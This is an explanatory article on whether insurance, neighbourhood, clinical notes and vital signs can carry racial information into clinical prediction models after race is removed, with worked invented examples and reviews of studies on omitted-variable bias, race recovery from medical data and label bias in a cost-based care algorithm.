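# Proxies for Race in Clinical Prediction: Can Social Determinants Reproduce Racial Bias?

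## What does it mean for a variable to stand in for race?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of a health outcome from recorded facts about the patient. Doctors use such models to decide who needs a scan or a drug and, in transplantation, who gets an organ. For decades, many of the models in American medicine included the patient's race. Since 2019, medical societies have been removing it, and some of the replacement models use neighbourhood, insurance or income instead. In the United States these are correlated with race, so a model that omits race may still contain a good deal of racial information. People often confuse the question of how much it contains with the question of whether that does any harm.

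### From a record to a decision

Researchers build most of these models by fitting a regression to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. A regression is a statistical method that weights each input by how strongly it is associated with the outcome. For a new patient, the formula multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Machine-learning models use more complicated calculations, but they also turn facts about a patient into an estimate.

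The Society of Thoracic Surgeons publishes a calculator for heart surgery that has more than 60 inputs, including race. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) reports that the calculator estimated a 0.492% risk of death for a low-risk white patient having a coronary bypass. Changing only the race entry to Black raised the estimate by nearly a fifth, to 0.586%. A race coefficient is the number in a formula that produces this kind of difference.

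A risk estimate affects care only when someone uses it to make a decision. One way is to set a threshold, such as treating everyone whose risk is above 10%. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) describes a similar convention in lung testing, where a result below the 5th percentile of a healthy reference population may count as abnormal. The other way is to rank patients, which is hard to avoid when there are fewer organs than patients. Errors affect the two methods differently. With a 10% threshold, an error that raises a patient's estimate from 3% to 4% doesn't change the treatment, but one that raises it from 9.5% to 10.5% does. In a ranking, even a small error can move one patient ahead of another, who is then worse off.

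You can't tell whom a racial difference in a risk score hurts without knowing how the hospital uses the score. The surgical calculator rated Black patients as higher risk, which Vyas and colleagues feared could steer them away from operations. An American Heart Association score for patients admitted with heart failure added three points for anyone "nonblack", so it rated Black patients as lower risk, and doctors using it to allocate care might give them less.

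### Race as an entry in a record

The race entered in a medical record is a social category. American clinicians and researchers mostly use the categories of the federal Office of Management and Budget, which in 2020 recognised five races and two ethnicities and has since added "Middle Eastern or North African". Such categories can change without any change in people's genes. In *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, the health policy organisation KFF calls race a socio-political system of categorisation and notes that genetic ancestry correlates poorly with the usual racial labels. Vyas and colleagues cite studies that have repeatedly found more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. They also ask which race a doctor should enter in a race-adjusted kidney formula for a patient with a white mother and a Black father, a question the guidelines did not answer.

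The entry can also be wrong or missing. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen describes having to guess or ask a patient's race at the end of a visit because a heart-risk calculator required it. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that US administrative databases are more likely to have race wrong for non-white patients. The review *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* includes a Canadian study in which only 1.4% of family physicians' electronic records documented race. This is a problem for new formulas as well as old ones, because anyone checking a new formula for racial bias needs the same field.

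Race is a poor guide to biology, but it predicts many health outcomes, largely because American society has sorted people by it. Segregation shaped where people live, which affects the air they breathe and the clinics they can reach. Many Americans get health insurance through a job, so unequal access to good jobs makes access to insurance unequal too. Treatment also differs by race. Vyas and colleagues cite a 2019 study of heart failure at a Boston hospital, where white patients who arrived as emergencies were admitted to the cardiology service more often than Black and Latinx patients. They argue that racial differences in large data sets most likely often reflect "the experience of being black in America rather than being black itself". That is a judgement about probable causes and won't hold for every outcome, but it explains why a crude social label can be statistically useful in a formula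 about the heart or kidneys.

### One patient's record

Suppose a hospital is considering a 52-year-old woman on dialysis for a kidney transplant. Her record includes her age, blood pressure, diabetes diagnosis and laboratory results. It also shows her zip code and that she has Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), rents a flat, works part-time as a home care aide, smoked until three years ago and missed two dialysis sessions last spring. It lists her race as "Black or African American".

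Her insurance, housing, job and neighbourhood are social determinants of health, the conditions of people's lives that affect their health. Her smoking and missed dialysis sessions are behavioural variables, which describe what a patient did. The line between the two is blurry, because a session she missed when her lift fell through would count as behaviour even though the cause was transport.

A prediction model without race as an input is race-neutral in a narrow sense, but its other inputs may still carry a lot of information about race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic has 100 Black and 100 white patients, and that 50 of the Black patients and 20 of the white patients have Medicaid. A patient picked at random has a 50% chance of being Black. If the patient has Medicaid, the chance rises to 50 out of 70, or 71%. If the patient does not, it falls to 50 out of 130, or 38%. Insurance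 is therefore a proxy for race in this clinic, meaning that it is statistically associated with race and so can carry racial information into a model with no race input.

This definition has some consequences that are easy to miss.

- Being a proxy is a matter of degree, and it depends on the place. In a clinic where everybody had Medicaid, insurance would carry no information about race whatsoever.
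- A proxy can also be a perfectly good predictor for reasons of its own. Patients with patchy insurance may struggle to pay for the drugs that stop the body rejecting a new kidney, and that would be true of a white patient as well. Finding that insurance goes along with race does not show that race is why insurance predicts anything.
- The standing-in can run in the other direction, with race as the proxy and social conditions as the thing it stands for.

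An older formula in obstetrics is an example of the last of these. It estimated the chance that a woman who had once had a caesarean section could give birth vaginally, and it lowered the estimate for African American and Hispanic women. Vyas and colleagues point out that the study behind it had found that marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success. The developers included race but left those two out. Researchers later rebuilt the formula without race, and AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* reports that the new version has excellent calibration, meaning that its predicted rates match the actual rates, and separates likely from unlikely successes about as well as the old one.

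### How medicine took race out

According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the movement against race in clinical formulas started with medical students and gained momentum after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. That June, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published online a critique by Vyas and colleagues that listed 13 tools that adjusted for race, including tools for breast cancer and kidney stones and the index that the US transplant system uses to judge donor kidneys.

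Developers put race into clinical tools because they found that it correlated with outcomes. Vyas and colleagues call this a defensible empirical logic, but they object to the step from correlation to clinical tool. If a racial difference came from genes, separate coefficients might be justified, though they think such cases are exceedingly unlikely. If it comes from poverty or worse treatment, the coefficient turns the result of past disadvantage into a reason for treating the next patient differently. They proposed three tests for any race adjustment: whether the evidence for it is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether using it would relieve or worsen inequities. Some adjustments failed the first test. A score for kidney stones gave three of its 13 points for being "nonblack", but race did not predict stones when other researchers tried the score on new patients.

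They did not want medicine to stop recording race, since without it nobody could see the disparities.

By May 2026, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, medical societies had removed race from their formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after caesarean. The cardiovascular change is the most relevant to proxies. The American Heart Association's scientists decided at the outset to exclude race from their new equations, PREVENT, although they accepted that it might stand for social circumstances, genetic predispositions or environmental exposures (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2023). PREVENT replaced the older race-based equation in US guidelines in March 2026, and it can also use the patient's zip code. A zip code can be linked to an area-level index, which gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same deprivation score. Patients may not see this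 as an improvement. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in a clinical calculator, but only 47.1% with a postal or zip code.

Race is still in most of the formulas that once had it. The trade magazine For The Record reported in spring 2025 on a study that had identified 48 calculators with race in them, of which developers had modified seven, the donor kidney index among them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi put the number that use race or ethnicity at 42 or more. And a revised formula is not the same as a revised practice:

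- In New York City, a coalition of seven health systems ended race adjustment in one of its three priority algorithms during its first two years, according to the NYC Health Department.
- Of eight institutions that chose to work on lung function tests, five were still planning in 2024, as the Digital Medicine Society found.
- The race-free kidney equation dates from 2021, yet McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, still describes its adoption as uneven. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) was still campaigning for doctors and pharmacists to use race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

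Two professional bodies, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons and the International Osteoporosis Foundation (2024), have declined to remove race from their tools, arguing that this would reduce accuracy too much and harm the patients it was meant to help. The Society told members of Congress that some of the members' well-intentioned recommendations might harm minority patients. The Foundation defends the race-specific US version of FRAX, a calculator for the ten-year risk of a bone fracture. It cites hip fracture rates up to 70% lower in Black women than in white women, and says that dropping race would damage the tool at least as much as dropping a patient's previous fractures, leading to unnecessary treatment. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) disagreed, partly because FRAX relies mainly on data from older white women and might hide risk in everyone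 else.

### Two questions

Removing race from a model's inputs does not necessarily remove racial differences from its predictions. Vyas and colleagues gave an example from outside medicine in 2020. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, does not take race as an input. But many of its inputs are associated with race, and it rates Black defendants as more likely to reoffend.

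Whether a clinical prediction tool works through race is a separate question from whether its predictions are wrong or harmful for a racial group, since either can be true without the other. A tool works through race when information about race shapes its output, whether that information comes from a race field or from other entries associated with race. Its predictions are wrong for a group when the outcome is regularly more or less common in that group than the model estimated. They are harmful when the decisions based on them leave the group worse off, which can happen even when the estimates are accurate.

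A lung function score carries some information about race, but in the clinic it still means what doctors take it to mean. The main American and European lung societies now recommend comparing everybody with one averaged standard. Black patients have lower measured lung volumes on average, so they also score lower on average against that standard, and the scores predict a patient's race somewhat better than chance. Yet Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude, from studies that followed patients to hospital admission or death, that patients with the same score have the same outlook whatever their race. Outside the clinic, the score can still put Black people at a disadvantage. A fire service that used it to screen applicants would turn away more Black applicants, even if it predicts mortality accurately.

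Conversely, a device can be less accurate for Black patients without using a proxy for race. The pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen from the light passing through the finger, has no race field, zip code or insurance status. Were and colleagues note that it still performs worse for Black patients than for white patients, largely because its makers developed it on data from mostly white patients. Skin pigment affects the light, but it interferes with the estimate rather than improving it, and the makers failed to correct for this. Removing proxies would not make the readings more accurate for Black patients, because the device's inputs contain none.

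## How can a model use race without being given it?

A regression weights its inputs to best fit the outcomes of past patients. If race helps to predict those outcomes and researchers leave it out, the weights on inputs correlated with race change to capture part of the effect that a race coefficient would have captured. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. According to *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), it occurs when an analysis leaves out a factor that affects the outcome and is correlated with a factor that the analysis includes. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) traces this view of proxies back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

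### The weight that insurance picks up

Take an invented clinic where a patient's risk of losing a transplanted kidney within five years follows this formula:

risk = a + bX + cR

X is 1 if the patient has public insurance and 0 if private. R is 1 if the record lists the patient as Black and 0 if it lists them as white. So a is the risk for a white patient with private insurance, b is the extra risk that goes with public insurance among patients of the same race, and c is the extra risk that goes with being Black among patients with the same insurance.

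R here stands for experiences that are more common among Black patients and that nobody recorded, such as a late referral or years of breathing polluted air, so c is not evidence of a biological difference. If the clinic recorded all of these experiences, c would fall to zero and the formula would not need R.

Now suppose the researchers drop R. The model can only tell patients apart by their insurance, so the best it can do is to give each patient the average risk of everyone with the same insurance. Write p₁ for the share of publicly insured patients who are Black, and p₀ for the share of privately insured patients who are:

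average risk with public insurance = a + b + cp₁

average risk with private insurance = a + cp₀

The new weight on insurance is the difference between these two lines, which is b + c(p₁ − p₀). If d is the difference in the share of Black patients, p₁ − p₀, then:

weight on insurance without race = b + cd

Without race in the model, the weight on insurance becomes b + cd. The added term, cd, is zero if race makes no difference to risk among patients with the same insurance (c is zero), or if the two insurance groups have the same racial make-up (d is zero).

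Suppose a patient's risk is 0.10, plus 0.02 if they have public insurance and 0.06 if they are Black. Of 100 patients with public insurance, 50 are Black, and of 100 with private insurance, 20 are, so the difference in the share of Black patients, d, is 0.30. If the model is fitted without race, the weight on insurance rises from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.038. The constant also rises, from 0.10 to 0.112, because a fifth of the privately insured patients have the extra 0.06. The model then predicts a risk of 0.150 for everyone with public insurance and 0.112 for everyone with private insurance.

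| Patients | Number | Actual risk | Prediction without race | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, public insurance | 50 | 18.0% | 15.0% | 3.0 points too low |
| White, public insurance | 50 | 12.0% | 15.0% | 3.0 points too high |
| Black, private insurance | 20 | 16.0% | 11.2% | 4.8 points too low |
| White, private insurance | 80 | 10.0% | 11.2% | 1.2 points too high |

The predictions are correct on average for each type of insurance but wrong for every patient. The model underpredicts risk for all the Black patients, and by the most for those with private insurance, because most privately insured patients are white. It adds three points to the predicted risk of white patients with public insurance for experiences they have not had.

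Leaving race out also widens the racial gap in predictions that comes from insurance. In this clinic, 71% of Black patients have public insurance, compared with 38% of white patients, so even an insurance weight of 0.02 would put the average prediction for Black patients about 0.7 percentage points above the average for white patients. With a weight of 0.038, the gap nearly doubles to about 1.3 points. That is still much smaller than the actual difference in risk, which is 6.7 points, so the model carries some information about race but not enough to get the risks right.

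The part of insurance's weight that comes from its correlation with race depends on where the researchers got their data. Tschantz imagines a variable that is uncorrelated with a protected trait in the world as a whole, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. In a hospital where race and public insurance were unrelated, the right weight for insurance would be 0.02, but a hospital that bought this clinic's model would get 0.038. The correlation can also hide an effect of insurance. If being Black were associated with a 0.06 lower risk, the weight on insurance would be 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.002, and public insurance would hardly seem to matter.

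The same arithmetic works with many inputs. Each one picks up c times the weight it would get in a second regression that used the same inputs to predict race. So a linear model without race makes the same predictions as a model that estimates the patient's chance of being Black from everything else in the record and multiplies that chance by c. With public insurance the chance is 50%, and 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.50 comes to 0.150, as before. Nobody programmed this estimate into the model, and you won't find it as a separate step in the code. (Most clinical formulas convert the sum into a probability, which makes the equality approximate.)

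### Borrowed weight and real causes

Some inputs have weight only because they are correlated with race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that the word "Baptist" in nurses' notes at a New York hospital helped to predict that a patient was Black. Being Baptist presumably has no effect on a kidney graft, so its b in the formula is zero. But if the share of Black patients were 30 percentage points higher among Baptists than among other patients, a model without race would still give the word a weight of 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018. Adding race to the model would reduce that weight to zero.

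At the other extreme, an input can be correlated with race but cause the outcome by itself. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele in a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia. The allele is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result carries information about race. But the allele causes the disease, and once the model has the test result, race adds little to the prediction. Tschantz thinks it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation, and even odder to call its use discrimination.

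The model gives insurance weight partly because it affects whether patients can afford anti-rejection drugs and partly because it is correlated with race. In the invented clinic, insurance has a weight of 0.038, of which 0.020 reflects its own effect and 0.018 comes from race. Banning insurance from the model would remove both parts. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method for removing only the part that comes from race, to lose less accuracy than a ban would.

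Researchers can estimate how much of an input's weight reflects its correlation with race by fitting the model with and without race and comparing the weights. Tschantz points out that this can mislead when two inputs contain the same information. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, may give one input a weight of 1 when it is alone but give each a weight of 0.5 when both are included. An auditor would then conclude that whichever input they started with was a proxy for the other. Deciding which one matters requires knowledge of the subject. Even a weight that stays the same when race is added doesn't prove that the input is a cause, since the weight on insurance could reflect income or something else that the model leaves out.

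Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, let an auditor exempt one input as a real cause of the outcome. They tried this on an approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Gang membership was the input most strongly associated with race, but it is also a plausible cause of being shot. Once they exempted it, the strongest remaining proxy for race was much weaker. Their rule still flags a combination of inputs that is much more closely associated with race than the exempted input is. For an input like insurance, though, the rule seems too lenient, because it exempts the borrowed 0.018 along with the 0.020.

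### Many weak proxies at once

Most entries in a medical record are weak predictors of race on their own, but a model can combine them. The usual measure of how well a model tells two groups apart is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If the groups are Black and white patients, the AUC is the share of all pairs of one Black and one white patient in which the model scores the Black patient as more likely to be Black, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. An AUC of 0.74 does not mean that the model identifies 74% of patients correctly.

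In the invented clinic, a guess from insurance alone is right in the 44% of pairs where the Black patient has public insurance and the white patient has private. In another 45%, both patients have the same kind, which counts as a tie. Ties get half credit, so the AUC is 0.44 plus half of 0.45, or about 0.66.

Suppose that ten facts in a record are each true of 60% of Black patients and 40% of white patients, and that within each group they are unrelated to one another. Predicting race from any one of them gives an AUC of 0.60, but counting how many of the ten are true raises it to 0.81. If the clinic has equal numbers of Black and white patients, a patient for whom eight of the ten are true has a 92% chance of being Black. Facts in real records overlap (people with low incomes are also more likely to rent), so each additional one would add less.

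Yeom and colleagues found this kind of build-up in data from outside medicine. They fitted a linear model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables, after removing those that measured race directly. The single variable most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had a squared correlation with it of 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85. This combination also affected the model's predictions, with a variance equal to 34% of theirs. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because related variables formed proxies nearly as strong.

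Race had an association of 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the predicted crime rate. Yeom and colleagues say the model amplified the bias, but some increase is expected because predictions lack the random variation in real crime figures.

A linear model adds up its inputs. More flexible models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, can also use one input differently depending on the values of others. Tschantz gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant if you also know which country they live in. A decision tree can first split people by country and then use language differently on each branch. A linear model can't do this without a special term for the combination, so checking inputs one by one, or only their sum, may miss much of the racial information that a flexible model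 can use.

Computer scientists call dropping the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), it is ineffective because the other features contain the same information. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) adds that omitting race makes any bias harder to find and correct, because the bias is spread across all the correlated inputs and there is no coefficient for race that an auditor can look at.

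### How well medical data reveal race

Some models are designed to infer race. Many records have no entry for it, so Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, trained a neural network to fill in race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories. The network was more accurate than logistic regression, decision trees and the other methods they compared it with.

Researchers became worried after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from such images. The team tested the obvious explanations, but none was enough to explain the results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55,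 and age, sex, disease and body size together gave about 0.65. In most cases one ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole, and even images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. The team did not identify the feature responsible.

Race is harder to predict from some kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports an AUC of only 0.57 for predicting white race from heart ultrasounds when the training data had the same mix of men and women in each racial group. When the researchers made age and sex differ between the groups, the AUC rose towards 0.85, because the model could recognise age and sex and use them to predict race. A high AUC can therefore reflect which patients were included in the data set.

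Adam and colleagues deleted explicit racial terms from nurses' notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 in New York. In the New York notes, they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that indicated race. Models could still distinguish Black from white patients, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Some of the predictive words were about disease, such as "sickle" and "hypertension". Others may have more to do with the nurses. "Bruising" and "pale" predicted that a patient was white, although nurses should record these signs in everybody. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race only lowered the Boston AUC to 0.73.

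When 42 doctors read ten of the Boston notes, they identified race correctly 54% of the time, and for most notes they said they were purely guessing. A doctor who reviewed a model's inputs for racial clues would probably miss the ones in these notes.

Even basic data such as vital signs can help a model predict race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from American intensive care units. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 white patients, matched as closely as they could on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model predicted race with an AUC of 0.74 and classified about two patients in three correctly. The Black patients were still slightly younger, which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,064 patients matched exactly on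 age, and the AUC rose to 0.78.

Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, which is less accurate on darker skin. A model that used pulse oximetry with heart and breathing rates had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when the oxygen readings came from a line in the patient's artery instead. The oximeter's error therefore makes its readings a proxy for race in any model that uses them. How staff measured blood pressure made almost no difference (0.64 with a cuff and 0.63 with an arterial line), and how often they took measurements predicted race only weakly (0.57).

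In the study, logistic regression scored only 0.61 on the full set of vital signs, below the more flexible models, but it reached 0.73 with just pulse oximetry, heart rate and breathing rate. Its poor result may therefore have had more to do with the extra inputs than with a subtle pattern it could not represent. The findings also call for caution because every patient had an arterial line, which makes them an unusual group, and because the best-performing model from the main analysis did no better than chance among patients with heart failure.

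It is easier to see how social variables can act as proxies for race, because American neighbourhoods are well known to differ by race. *Evaluating the impact of neighborhood socioenvironmental burden on patient characteristics and survival* (Semaan, Connor and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,030 people who had received a liver transplant in Houston. It scored each patient's neighbourhood for pollution and social disadvantage, then compared the most burdened areas (a score of at least 0.75 out of 1) with the rest. Black patients made up 14.9% of recipients from high-burden neighbourhoods and 6.7% of the others. Hispanic patients made up 36.2% and 16.1%, and white patients 46.4% and 72.1%. Public insurance was also more common in the high-burden areas, at 44.0% against 33.8%.

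With these figures, the formula gives a d of about 0.08 for Black patients and 0.28 for Black and Hispanic patients together, close to the 0.30 in the invented clinic. The neighbourhood score is still a crude guide to an individual's race, since nearly half of the recipients from high-burden areas were white.

### Recoverable race may go unused

The studies of images, notes and vital signs trained models to predict race. A model that predicts death or graft failure has a different task, and it may have no use for the racial information in its inputs. Tschantz separates a variable's capacity to stand in for race from a model's actual use of it. The Houston transplant data illustrate the difference. Neighbourhood burden carried information about race, but five-year survival was 76.5% in the high-burden group and 78% in the other, which was not a statistically significant difference. A model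 of survival after transplant that researchers fitted to these patients would have little reason to give the neighbourhood score any weight. (These were all people who had already got a liver, so the figures don't show whether the neighbourhood affected who got one.)

The distinction is harder to check in neural networks. In a network that detects disease in X-rays, most of the layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer weights and adds the features to give a probability of disease. Gichoya and colleagues replaced the last layer of a disease model and trained only the new layer to predict race. The new layer could predict race even where race and disease were poorly correlated, and they concluded that disease models were at risk of using race.

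Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that success on this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race. For example, suppose a network produces two features and the disease layer adds them. One patient has a 4 and a 2, and another has a 2 and a 4. Both add up to 6, so both patients get the same disease prediction. A new layer could instead subtract the second feature from the first, which gives 2 for the first patient and −2 for the second. If all the Black patients had the first patient's values and all the white patients had the second's, the new layer would identify race perfectly, even though the disease prediction didn't use it. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, because it will flag every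 model that uses race, along with an unknown number that don't.

Breast imaging provides some evidence that race can be recovered from a model's features even if the model didn't learn to use race as a shortcut. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, researchers built race predictors on top of three models for estimating breast density. The predictors' AUCs were between 0.79 and 0.83, and they were similar whether or not the density model had been trained on racially varied data. A model trained on data with no racial variation is unlikely to have learned to use race as a shortcut.

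When an outcome depends on race, a model can learn this from clinical notes even if it isn't given race. Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and an invented treatment. They randomly assigned half of their patients a condition that called for the treatment, so the condition was equally common in Black and white patients. They then biased the treatment decisions so that eligible Black patients got the treatment less often. A model trained on these decisions was given the condition and the notes, but not race. With a bias of 30 percentage points in the training data, the model recommended the treatment to Black patients nearly 10 points less often than to white patients, and with a bias of 10 points the gap was 3 points. Because the condition was assigned at random, the model could only have produced this gap by picking up race from the notes. Adam and colleagues suggest that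 the gap was smaller than the original bias because the model could not recover race perfectly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for signs that real X-ray models use race, while accepting that a model can contain demographic information without using it. They trained many versions of each model with different settings. The versions from which race was easier to recover tended to have larger racial gaps in how often they missed disease. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. This is fairly strong evidence that some of these models use race, although a training setting could have both made race easier to recover and widened the gaps. Gaps in error rates can also have other sources. In one of the data sets that Glocker and colleagues used, a model wrongly cleared 23% of ill Black patients, against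 a target of 20%. This excess disappeared when they resampled the test patients to balance race, age and how common disease was, but some differences remained for fluid around the lungs.

Ordinary hospital records may reveal less about race than images do. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used 376,211 emergency visits in Boston to train neural networks to predict whether a patient would be admitted. The inputs included age, sex, vital signs, urgency and the patient's main complaint, and one version of the model also included race. Adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for white patients. It would have changed nothing if the other inputs had already revealed race completely.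 The researchers trained each version 50 times to average out random variation. In a dataset with equal numbers from each group, shuffling the race labels reduced the differences to less than one point.

So the model without race had not fully reconstructed it, and may have used only part of the racial information available. For predicting admission, the AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it, so this usual measure of accuracy would not have revealed a difference between the models.

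## What if the data or the outcome are already unequal?

Even if a developer removed race and everything correlated with it from a model's inputs, the model could still disadvantage Black patients, because the data behind it may already be unequal. The outcome it predicts may be a poor measure of what patients need. Hospitals may have recorded an important input less accurately for one group than for another. Or the developer may know the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to treat, and those choices may have differed by race.

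### The programme that predicted cost

A model's label is the outcome it is trained to predict. If the label more accurately reflects what matters for one group than for another, the model has label bias. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complicated illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

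*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but its makers had deliberately left out race.

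Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients, so the gap was not just a difference in recorded diagnoses.

The bias came from the label, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. The programme was for people with high health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill they were compared with white patients.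 Everyone in the study had insurance, so being uninsured does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients had more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also reduced the care Black patients received. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis.

The team simulated the effect on the programme by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm would know in advance, so the 46.5% indicates the size of the problem, not the result of a better algorithm.

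A second experiment is more informative about the remedy. The team trained three new models without race that differed only in the label. The table gives the results for the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
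| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share with the same inputs. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which matters because the programme exists partly to save money.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected very little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

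The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The rest of the industry seems to have moved more slowly. Obermeyer told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that developers were still selling many cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". Poor and rural patients lose out in the same way, because they also get less care than they need. *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025), Obermeyer's testimony to the House, cited reviews which found that many AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration came with limited information on calibration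 or bias. Obermeyer was still discussing the question in June 2026, in a podcast episode titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (KFF, 2026). Neither testimony gives the number of hospitals that still choose patients by predicted cost.

### Perfectly calibrated to the wrong outcome

The cost algorithm was roughly calibrated within groups, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same costs. Even perfect calibration would not have helped, as an invented example shows.

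Suppose a model predicts the chance that a patient will have high medical costs next year. Only seriously ill patients have high costs, but 80% of these patients do if they are white, compared with 50% if they are Black, because Black patients have more trouble getting care. The model gives every patient a score of either 20% or 40%.

| Score | Patients | Expensive next year | Seriously ill |
|---|---|---|---|
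| 20% | 100 white | 20 | 25 |
| 20% | 100 Black | 20 | 40 |
| 40% | 100 white | 40 | 50 |
| 40% | 100 Black | 40 | 80 |

The scores are exactly right about cost in both groups, but a programme for the seriously ill that admits everyone who scores 40% would admit 50 white patients who aren't ill and turn away 40 Black patients who are.

Adding race to this model would change nothing, because among patients with the same score, race does not help predict cost and its coefficient would be zero. An auditor with only the cost data would also find no fault in the model. Finding the bias requires a separate measure of illness, like the laboratory results in the hospital study. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) write in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that the definition of calibration does not explicitly forbid a model from preserving an existing bias.

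Labels can also mislead when they don't involve money. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues describe an early heart-risk score that predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. If used to estimate overall heart risk, the score would miss part of the risk Black Americans face. The paper also discusses a model that estimates the years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, for reasons that include income and where they live, so the model may estimate that they would gain less from screening.

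The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, which ranks American kidney transplant candidates by how long they are likely to live with a new kidney, raises a similar problem. If poverty shortens some candidates' lives, the score may predict their survival accurately and still rank them lower. Whether to call this label bias depends on the purpose of allocation. Expected survival is the right thing to measure, however unjust its causes, if the aim is to get the most years of life from each kidney, but not if the aim is to help the people who need one most.

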